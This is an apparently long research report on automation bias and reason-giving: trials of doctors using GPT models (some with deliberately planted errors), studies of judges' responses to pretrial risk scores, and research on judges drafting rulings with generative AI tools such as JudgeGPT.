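Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but the trials with newer models provide less evidence about doctors' reasons. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised study from April 2026, in which 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for the kind of cases they would normally send to a specialist for advice. Each physician wrote two plans without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked.

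Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but their plans were still worse than those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the chat sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice.

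So these physicians weren't simply copying the AI either. But the rubric scored actions, such as ordering a urine culture, and not the reasons for them. A physician who left out a recommended test would get the same score whether she thought it unnecessary for this patient or hadn't read that far down the screen.

### When the advice contains deliberate errors

In all of these trials, the AI was usually right, so a doctor who relied on it heavily could still score well. An experiment from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included deliberate errors in some of the advice. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians,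 the recommendations in three of the cases contained the errors.

Three graders who did not know which group each physician was in marked the candidate diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The proportion whose top diagnosis was correct was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the advice.

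The overall score combines evidence with diagnoses and next steps, so it doesn't show whether the physicians' evidence got worse or only their conclusions did. Because the design resembles the test of faithful reasons described earlier, researchers could learn more by rereading the answers and counting how often physicians who followed a planted error cited findings that supported the error without mentioning ChatGPT.

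A follow-up trial tried warning physicians about doubtful advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating based on the judgments of three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

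The traffic light gave these physicians a cue to check the advice but did not identify what was wrong with it, so those who corrected an error probably did some of the reasoning themselves. However, they also had help from three more AI systems, and the trial cannot show how well they would have detected the errors without the light.

### Explanations for radiologists and dermatologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with scans and a short description. Some radiologists worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

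The step-by-step format worked best. Radiologists who saw it were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw the list of five were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. This is surprising, because the list most resembles what medical schools teach and what earns points on the structured reflection rubric. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

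The researchers also think that the step-by-step argument helped radiologists detect errors, but their figures support this only when it is compared with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the step-by-step argument, and 25% to 31% with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it argued step by step, which accounts for some of the benefit. The step-by-step format still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

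The quality of the explanation made little difference to whether radiologists followed the advice. When GPT-4 reached the correct diagnosis step by step, they agreed 91% of the time if its explanation was correct and 94% of the time if the explanation was wrong. In the earlier experiment with architectural styles, wrong explanations led people to reject correct advice, a mistake the radiologists seem to have avoided. But the radiology study collected only diagnoses, so it is unclear whether radiologists who agreed despite a wrong explanation had noticed the fault and had a better argument of their own, or had missed it and might have repeated it in their reports.

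Training also matters. A dermatology study of 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians first appeared as *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, some of the AI systems gave only a prediction and a confidence level, while others added similar images, heat maps of the parts of the picture that influenced the prediction, or a plain-language explanation.

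The plain-language explanations produced both the largest gains and the largest losses in laypeople's accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's university department, reports that they raised it by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who did the same task, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

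In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, says the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. He thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users it can become part of the evidence. The results fit this view, but they concern diagnostic accuracy, not the ability to give reasons. An experienced physician can also reject bad advice because the picture looks wrong to her, before she can say why.

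The physicians deferred to the AI more if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment, especially if it came with a plain-language explanation. Everett and colleagues found no such harm when doctors saw the AI's recommendation first, and those doctors' decisions were even slightly better. But the AI in their study scored nearly 90%, so deferring to it usually raised a doctor's score, and such a trial can make deference look like good reasoning.

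In an earlier mammography experiment, experienced radiologists also did worse when AI advice was wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated reading experiments like this one as needing confirmation, because they may not reflect how people read scans in a clinic. The experiment also recorded only the radiologists' ratings, not how they would have justified them.

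### Citations that seem to support the answer

An AI system can also cite guidelines or textbooks so that a doctor can check the basis for its advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, she saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change her own.

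Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% otherwise. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A wrong answer that a textbook passage seems to support may also be more tempting for other reasons, and physicians who already find an answer convincing may judge its sources generously. Still, these physicians read the sources, as advocates of checkable explanations recommend, and many then gave up a correct answer. Those who did could have justified their new answer to a colleague by citing a published source they had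 read, but their reason would still have been wrong.

### Radiologists who could not trace the AI's result

Doctors have also refused to use AI results when they couldn't see what the results were based on. For a study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help detect breast cancer and lung cancer, and to estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgment and came with no explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

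Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently used the AI's results in their final judgments. They took the time to work out how a result might relate to what they could see and already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not use the results in their decisions. They lost whatever the AI might have detected, but they also avoided signing reports on grounds they couldn't explain.

This fieldwork with real patients shows how radiologists worked, not how good their stated reasons were. The tools also gave no argument for their results, and the radiologists in two of these departments could tell that something was missing. Language models now give an argument with almost any answer, whether or not it reflects how they reached that answer. A doctor who reads a fluent explanation may no longer notice that she still doesn't know where the result came from.

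### Separating the doctor's reasoning from the AI's

A doctor who scores 85% with AI at hand may have used it to extend her own reasoning or copied its reasoning into the grid. Graders who see only the finished grid would give both the same score. Even where the trials make wholesale copying unlikely, they cannot show how much of any particular answer came from the AI.

Comparing a doctor's answer with her chat log would help, but shared content is weak evidence of copying. Two doctors may both mention the knee operation because they read the same record. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows that this problem can be large. In the study, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors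 saw them in only some.

When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who saw them gave a matching diagnosis in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for doctors who never saw them. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the agreement would apparently have happened without the AI's suggestions. The study scored only diagnoses, but researchers could apply the same method to reasons by counting how often doctors cite the same findings as an AI whose answer they haven't seen.

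Planting a small, distinctive error in the AI's explanation would give clearer evidence. Suppose the AI correctly diagnoses a clot but wrongly states that the patient's operation was on his hip. A doctor who writes "recent hip surgery" has taken that finding from the AI without checking the record. The trials with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendations measured the effect on overall scores, but errors only in the explanation would show which reasons doctors had copied, even when their diagnosis was correct.

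None of this shows whether a doctor understands a reason she took from the AI. A colleague can test this by hiding the screen and changing the case. If the AI cited recent surgery as a reason to suspect a clot, the colleague can ask whether she would still suspect one if the operation had been three years ago. She will probably struggle to adjust her answer if she only remembers the AI's wording and doesn't understand why recent surgery matters.

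Researchers could run a larger study by adapting the essay experiment by Liu and colleagues. One group of doctors would work through cases with AI and another without it, and then both would reason through a new case alone. The researchers should report the marks for findings separately, so that a correct diagnosis could not hide weak evidence. If the AI group did better on the new case, it probably learned something from the AI's reasoning. If the two groups did equally well, any earlier advantage probably came from having the AI at hand. If the AI group did worse, that would suggest that using AI had weakened its reasoning, at least for a while. Finding out whether such a loss lasts would require longer studies, such as one of Polish doctors performing colonoscopies and research on how trainees acquire skills.

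## Judges' reasons for following or rejecting risk scores

Judges give reasons as part of their job, unlike the doctors in the diagnostic trials, who wrote theirs out because researchers asked them to. In many US courts, judges see a risk score at the pretrial hearing, shortly after an arrest, when they decide whether someone not yet convicted can go home until trial. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or cash bail, or order detention. Hearings often take about five minutes, which leaves little time to give reasons.

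### From a criminal record to a recommendation

*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) describes how one common tool, the Public Safety Assessment, works. A pretrial officer looks up nine facts about the defendant, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The tool weights these facts and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation. At the time of the study, the options ran from release without conditions, through levels of supervision, to detention.

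Few of these tools are AI in the current sense. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, notes that most use older statistical formulas with a handful of inputs, which makes their scores easier to dispute. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which runs the city's own tool, gives judges a report showing how it arrived at the score and the recommendation. Those judges are better placed to give reasons for following or rejecting the advice than the radiologists who could not trace an AI result to anything on the scan.

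Suppose a simplified tool gives a defendant two points for missing court in the past two years and one point for a pending case, and recommends release for anyone with three points or fewer. A man charged with burglary missed a hearing last year and has a case pending. He scores three, so the tool recommends release, but the judge sets bail.

A judge who finds the tool's recommendation too lenient might explain that the defendant missed court last year. That is true and relevant, but it is a poor reason to disagree because the tool has already given him two points for it. She could argue that two points are too few, but she would need data to support a claim about how thousands of defendants behave. She would have a much better reason if the relative he planned to live with had told the court that the defendant was about to leave the state, because the tool has no information about that.

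Risk assessment tools used in court omit much of what a judge may consider. In a 2017 New Jersey appeal, Judge Sabatino had to address how a defendant's juvenile record should affect the detention decision, because the risk scores did not reflect it. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* argue that the legal question in a detention decision is whether any conditions of release would be enough to bring the person back to court and protect the public. The tools estimate risk without accounting for how supervision would change it. A judge who orders detention and cites only a high score has therefore not answered that question.

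### Who has to explain what

Under the New Jersey statute (2021), a court that departs from a risk assessment's recommendation when setting the terms of release must explain why in the release document. The provision does not require a court to explain why it followed the recommendation. If judges do only what it requires, the files will accumulate reasons for rejecting scores but few for accepting them. That would matter most when a score is wrong. If the missed hearing in the burglary case belonged to another man with the same name, a judge who had to write down why she relied on it might notice the mistake, and so might a defence lawyer who read her note.

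In other places, the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the risk score. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 10.19.170* (1996) requires judges to state reasons when they release someone accused of a violent offence without bail. In Harris County, Texas, judges record the reasons and evidence for their decision on the bail form, whether they grant or refuse release.

New Jersey's rule may lead judges to record fewer or weaker reasons when they follow a recommendation than when they reject one. Researchers could test this directly by counting and grading the reasons in both kinds of decision, then comparing the difference with that in a place like Harris County. Nobody seems to have done this, though two studies of New Jersey courtrooms come closest.

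Rengifo and colleagues (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, observed a random sample of 372 hearings in two courts. In 39% of them, the judge showed at least one sign of reduced review. The researchers checked, for example, whether judges openly told defendants their risk scores and monitoring conditions. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommendation in only 16% of cases, so in at least 23% of hearings the judge's review was limited and the prosecutor did not contest the recommendation. This fits the idea that people explain less when nobody disputes the score, but doesn't prove it, because review may have been just as limited in contested hearings.

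Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and examined the reasons judges gave for departing from the Public Safety Assessment. Departures were common, and most defendants were detained or placed under the strictest monitoring, including some whom the tool rated as lower risk. If the duty to explain departures was meant to discourage them, it had little success here. Because the study examined reasons only for departures, it cannot show whether judges said less when they agreed with the tool.

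### How often judges follow the score

Most of the other evidence is about judges' decisions, not their reasons. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study from the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges varied widely in how often they followed advice to release defendants. About 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The judges' age, previous occupation and other recorded characteristics explained only half of this variation.

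*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool uses seven items to score people from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those more likely to return to court. It recommended release without conditions for 88% of people. Judges agreed with that advice far more often for minor charges than for serious ones.

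| Charge | Released without conditions, all cases | Judge followed advice to release | Judge followed advice not to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 25% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 42% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 78% | 83% | 75% |

In the first row, the gap between the 30% of recommendations to release that judges matched and the 96% of recommendations against release mostly reflects how rarely they released anyone charged with a violent felony. It isn't good evidence that judges ignore lenient advice and obey strict advice. Judges released only a quarter of the people facing such a charge, so a judge who ignored the score and released a random quarter would have matched 25% of the recommendations to release and 75% of the others. Both actual figures are higher than that. For misdemeanours, random decisions would have matched only 22% of the recommendations against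 release, while judges matched 75%.

A decision that matches the risk score may rest on reasons the judge formed without it. Goh, Rempel and Weill stress that they cannot tell whether judges looked at the tool's recommendation, since a judge who considers missed court dates on her own will often agree with a formula that includes them.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* offers better evidence of influence, from a natural experiment. It compares bail decisions that judges made with an explicit recommendation to decisions they made without one. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation may change how much blame a judge risks, because a judge who followed it can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, the recommendation influences her even if it gives her no new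 information about the defendant, and she is unlikely to cite self-protection as a reason in her ruling.

### What judges say about it

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of them. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, said of the risk score that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for a decision the victim opposes, and that he then tells the court the statute and the score guide his decision. Another, Brown, said he checks how a high score came about to see whether he agrees with it. He also said the score is most useful when he has just run into court and has no time to read the file, which is also when he cannot check the score.

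In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, judges began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When the score did not support their decision, they habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a perfunctory moral assessment of the case. So judges often gave little reasoning whether they followed the score or overrode it. A rule like New Jersey's can make a judge write an explanation, but the judge could still write only "despite the score, the charge is serious."

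But a judge called Garcia gave reasons that a lawyer could challenge, because they identified what she thought the tool had got wrong. She described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. She dismissed his high score because it came from a long criminal history that she thought had little to do with who he was now. In another case, which Esthappan watched, she detained a man with a low score because he had allegedly used a gun with an extended magazine. She had complained in her interview that the scores didn't account for weapons.

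The judges had the score when they gave these reasons, so these are examples of assisted reason-giving. The interviews also rely on judges' self-reports. In DeMichele and colleagues' interviews, the judges who most liked the Public Safety Assessment thought it especially useful for younger and less experienced colleagues, and tended to say that in their own cases it confirmed what they had already decided. Like the participants in the moral-advice experiments, these judges may underestimate how much advice sways them. Nobody has checked their impressions against what they would have decided without the tool.

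### Reasons that count the same fact twice

Researchers can look for double counting in judges' decisions without reading their reasons. Among people the New York tool recommended for release, judges were less likely to release those with earlier warrants, recent convictions, pending cases or no current address, although the tool had already taken these facts into account. RAND's researchers similarly found that judges who departed from the advice often penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did.

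Double counting can be defensible because the New York tool uses broad categories, so within the group recommended for release, people with more warrants are somewhat less likely to return. But the judges' caution went well beyond that difference. When people with a perfect score of 25 faced a violent felony charge, judges released only 39% of them without conditions, although a validation study found that 96% of people with that score attended every court date. The practice also had unequal effects. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges released 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants without conditions. Adjusting for criminal history, housing and other factors cut the gap from 17 percentage points to 9.

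New York law lets judges set bail to secure a person's return to court, but not because they think the person is dangerous. When the tool recommended releasing someone charged with a violent felony involving a gun, judges released the person without conditions in 11% of cases. However, a separate study found that people charged with felony weapons offences were more likely than others to return to court. Judges may sincerely believe the opposite, and since 2022 the law has required them to consider a history of using or possessing firearms. But a judge whose real concern is public safety has a motive to describe it as a concern about flight. Her stated reason would then be legally acceptable but not her real one, whether or not she had looked at the score.

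The New York and RAND studies infer what influenced judges from patterns in their decisions. Checking whether judges' stated reasons match those influences also requires reading the reasons. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) did some of this in Harris County in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, though they were not studying the effect of a risk tool. They fitted simple decision rules to 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates, using facts such as age, warrants and pending cases. About 18% of the decisions did not fit any good rule for that magistrate. For 17 of the magistrates, a small set of rules reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

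The researchers then read the records of 100 decisions that did not fit. They traced every one to an error on the form, a record from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the database lacked. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, for example, the magistrate's notes described a more violent attack in the one where she refused release without cash bail. The notes helped explain that decision, but the researchers were looking for an explanation, and almost any detailed note about an assault will contain a fact that could serve as one. The evidence would be stronger if readers who had not seen the decision could predict it from the notes. The researchers would also need to check ordinary cases, where a magistrate's notes may discuss the assault at length while her decisions largely follow the defendant's age and warrants.

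### Whether overrides improve on the score

An override implies that the judge knows something about the defendant that makes the score misleading. If the judge is right, overrides should lead to better outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) tested this with bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers could compare judges and the tool on the same goal.

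Releasing more people leads to more missed hearings and arrests, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate to avoid penalising lenient judges. Suppose a judge releases 50 of 100 defendants, and 10 of them (20%) miss court or are arrested. If the tool had released the 50 people with the lowest scores, and only 8 of them (16%) would have missed court or been arrested, her overrides raised the rate by 4 percentage points. Some of the tool's 50 are people she detained, so nobody can observe what they would have done. The researchers estimated this from the results of other judges, some of them more lenient, who received similar cases more or less at random.

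On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random choices. The roughly 10% who did better than the tool seemed to make good use of information it lacked. The judges who did worse were more likely to react to events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people.

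Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a further finding from the published version of the study, that judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not especially predictive of misconduct. Such an address is specific and sounds relevant, so it would look like a good reason in a ruling, and a reader of that ruling would have no way to know that it was a poor guide.

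The study did not collect judges' stated reasons, and a judge can have sound reasons for a decision that turns out badly. Still, if most judges' overrides do no better than chance, the facts that lead them to override cannot be very useful for predicting risk. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a study of the Public Safety Assessment in which the tool's recommendations were harsher than judges' own decisions and misclassified more people, so some overrides in such a court would correct the tool's errors.

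### Independent decisions, weak explanations

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on risk tools. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time, and having it made no significant difference to their error rates. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that a risk tool's influence declined over time, whereas it should have grown if judges were losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

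Judges plainly have not become passive and are quite willing to override risk scores, although Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can still tip a close case. But a judge can disagree with a score without having a good reason to. For example, a judge who sets bail in every gun case overrides the tool often and may hardly think about the individual defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say research has only begun to answer why judges override. The evidence on double counting and on outcomes suggests that many of their reasons are weak.

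Judges' stated reasons were a poor guide to their decisions well before most of these courts had a risk score, so the scores did not necessarily make the reasons weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, which means some judges were already deferring to another person's advice. In a later experiment, a rule with just two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Outside criminal law, US courts have applied tests of up to thirteen factors in trademark cases while apparently relying on two.

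No study found for this report compares the same judges' reasons before and after a tool was introduced. Such a study may be possible because many courts keep recordings or transcripts of hearings. Researchers could take hearings from a year before and a year after the tool's introduction, remove any mention of the score, and have lawyers grade how specific the reasons were and whether they addressed the legal question. A comparison with judges in a neighbouring county without the tool would show whether reasons were changing anyway. Grading followed and rejected recommendations separately would also test whether judges who must explain only their overrides give thin reasons when they follow the tool. Some legal scholars would go further and require written reasons whenever a judge does more than release someone on a promise to return.

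Once the tool was in use, even that study would not measure how well judges give reasons without it, unless the court sometimes withheld the score. The reasons being graded would at least be in the judges' own words, since a risk tool supplies only a number and a recommendation. Judges who draft their rulings with generative AI can get the reasons from it as well.

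## Judges' rulings drafted with generative AI

The AI's share of a ruling's reasoning depends largely on when the judge uses it. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for keeping her deposit because of a scratched floor. She has a photograph from the day she moved in that shows the same scratches.

In a decide-first workflow, the judge reads the file, concludes from a photograph that a tenant did not cause the damage in dispute, and asks the AI to write this up. In a summary-first workflow, the AI condenses the file and the judge reasons from the summary. If the summary omits the photograph, she may do all the reasoning herself and still miss the fact that should have decided the case. In a proposal-first workflow, the AI drafts a ruling for the tenant, with reasons, and the judge reads it, agrees and signs it.

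All three could produce the same text, and the boundaries between them are loose. A judge who decides first may tell the AI only that the tenant wins and leave it to find the grounds. The AI might write that the landlord missed a legal deadline for listing his deductions. That reason may be true and legally sufficient, but if the judge never considered it, the ruling justifies her decision after the fact with a reason the software supplied.

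### How US judges use it

*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how several US judges use AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uploads court filings to get a timeline of the case and the parties' claims. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided. Christopher Patterson, who heads a Florida circuit court, likes to start from an AI draft and then add relevant facts and case law. Both say they do not let AI decide their rulings.

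The order in which Patterson works still matters to the reasons he gives. A judge who starts from a finished draft already has a conclusion in front of her, like a doctor who finds a diagnosis already in the record, and the draft influences which facts she thinks are worth adding.

Wu also reports on a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, which Rodriguez co-authored. More than 60% had used at least one of several popular AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22% used AI daily or weekly. Those figures cover any judicial task, so they don't show how many judges had AI write their reasons, and some may have asked it only for a chronology.

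Even before generative AI, not all judges wrote their own rulings. Law clerks draft many rulings in US federal courts, and a judge can sign one without having worked out the reasoning herself. But she can ask the clerk how he interpreted a particular piece of evidence.

### The duty to state reasons

Judges in many legal systems must explain their rulings. In Europe, this duty is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A court has to answer only the arguments that could decide the case, and it can sometimes simply endorse a lower court's reasons. In the deposit case, a judge who ruled for the landlord would have to address the photograph.

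*The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) identifies three goals behind judges' duty to give reasons for their decisions. Reasons make a decision transparent, so the parties can understand it and judge whether to appeal. They make unelected judges accountable by exposing arbitrary uses of power. They support the court's legitimacy, which Hendrickx understands as people's belief that the court is worthy of its role.

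She distinguishes a formal duty to give reasons, whether or not they are correct, from a substantive duty to give more detailed and robust reasoning. A language model can produce enough text to meet the formal duty in seconds, and a good one may often meet the substantive duty too. As she describes them, a judge could meet either duty with reasons that did not lead to the decision, or that the judge could not have given unaided.

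Hendrickx focuses on legitimacy and thinks AI drafting could strengthen or weaken it. Faster research might leave judges more time to justify their decisions. A judge could also submit her own reasoning to a chatbot and ask for criticism. Hendrickx's example is a US appeal judge who asked ChatGPT in 2024 about the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", because the outcome of a robbery case depended partly on whether the robber had physically restrained a victim.

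Hendrickx thinks the harm is greatest when a judge copies the AI's output, and smaller when the judge borrows parts of it but writes most of the ruling. She also worries about the models' training data. Dutch courts publish only about 4% of their judgments and Belgian courts about 1%, so even a summary of the case law may rest on an unrepresentative sample.

Her account of copying seems right about the judge's part in the reasoning, but less clearly right about legitimacy. If legitimacy depends on what people believe about a court, a fluent AI-written ruling might increase it, at least until readers learn that an AI wrote the reasons. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and that someone takes editorial responsibility for. A judge who reads and signs an AI draft could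 well qualify for the exemption, so readers may not find out.

### What judges leave out of their own reasons

Even without AI, judges' written reasons are an incomplete record of what influenced them. In an experiment published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. The judges had up to an hour with the trial judgment, the briefs, the statute and one earlier appeal decision. The experimenters varied whether that precedent supported upholding the conviction, and whether the defendant had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation or had shown no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

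Judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, although the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, which depended on what counts as aiding and abetting. In their short written rationales, the judges cited the precedent, the statute and occasionally policy, but none mentioned sympathy.

The size of that effect is very uncertain because the study split 31 judges among four versions of the case. Oddly, judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversing it. Remorse might also have seemed relevant to a judge considering the defendant's state of mind. As with the experiments on moral advice, the result cannot show which judges gave unfaithful rationales.

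In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times, with summaries in place of the longest documents. The model tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its rationales, compared with 61% for the judges. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, its rationales often mentioned the defendant's good conduct but described it as irrelevant.

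Posner and Saran also point out that training a model on published opinions would be unlikely to teach it about sympathy, because judges do not write about it. If a judge wants to reverse a conviction because she feels sorry for the defendant, and asks an AI for a draft, she will probably get a page about precedent and statute, much like the one she would probably have written herself. When judges already leave out a reason like this, AI drafting may do little to make their rulings less faithful to their actual reasoning.

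However, drafting rulings with AI could remove some clues that something has gone wrong. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction while giving reasons that suggested they meant to uphold it. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's answers and consider this a strength of the model. But when a ruling's reasons do not fit its result, readers can see that the judge may have made a slip or been swayed by something the ruling does not mention. An AI that writes reasons to fit a result the judge has supplied will probably produce fewer of these mismatches, even when the result is a mistake.

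### The JudgeGPT experiment

Most of what is known about AI drafting in working courts comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and gives its trial judges little help with research or writing. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant for these courts, and tested it with 1,559 volunteers, about half the country's trial judges, in 118 district courts.

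JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and links its answer to them in footnotes, which the judge can open to check the source. This addresses part of Hendrickx's worry about training data.

The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a targeted course of six 90-minute lectures on using it for judicial work, including how to check its citations. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT. The targeted course increased use of JudgeGPT, with judges assigned to it sending about 212 messages each, compared with about 25 for those given JudgeGPT and the general course.

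Court records count resolved cases by district, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had taken the targeted course in spring 2024. The median share, about a fifth, was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year than a share of zero, or 6.3% of the average. This comparison is weaker than one between individual judges, because a district's share depended partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, and only one year of records followed the course. However, the researchers found that districts with higher and lower shares had looked similar before the course.

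The same increase in trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19, a difference that was only borderline significant. This suggests that faster work did not lead to more appeals, which is reassuring about the decisions. It is weaker evidence about the reasons given for them, since a losing party may accept a poor ruling because it reads well. The researchers could not yet measure how often higher courts reversed the rulings, which would be more informative.

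### How the researchers measured the writing

As part of their courses, judges submitted about 4,000 rulings from before and after the intervention. The researchers ran the text through software that detects AI writing and counted words and legal references. They also used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare earlier and later rulings by the same judge and pick the better one on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality.

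| Measure of later rulings | Judges without JudgeGPT | Estimated difference with JudgeGPT and targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Text classified as AI-written | 15% | 8.5 points higher |
| Length | About 1,850 words | About 100 words shorter, not significant |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | 2.9 fewer, not significant |
| Preferred to the same judge's earlier rulings | 42% of comparisons | 17 points higher, borderline significant |

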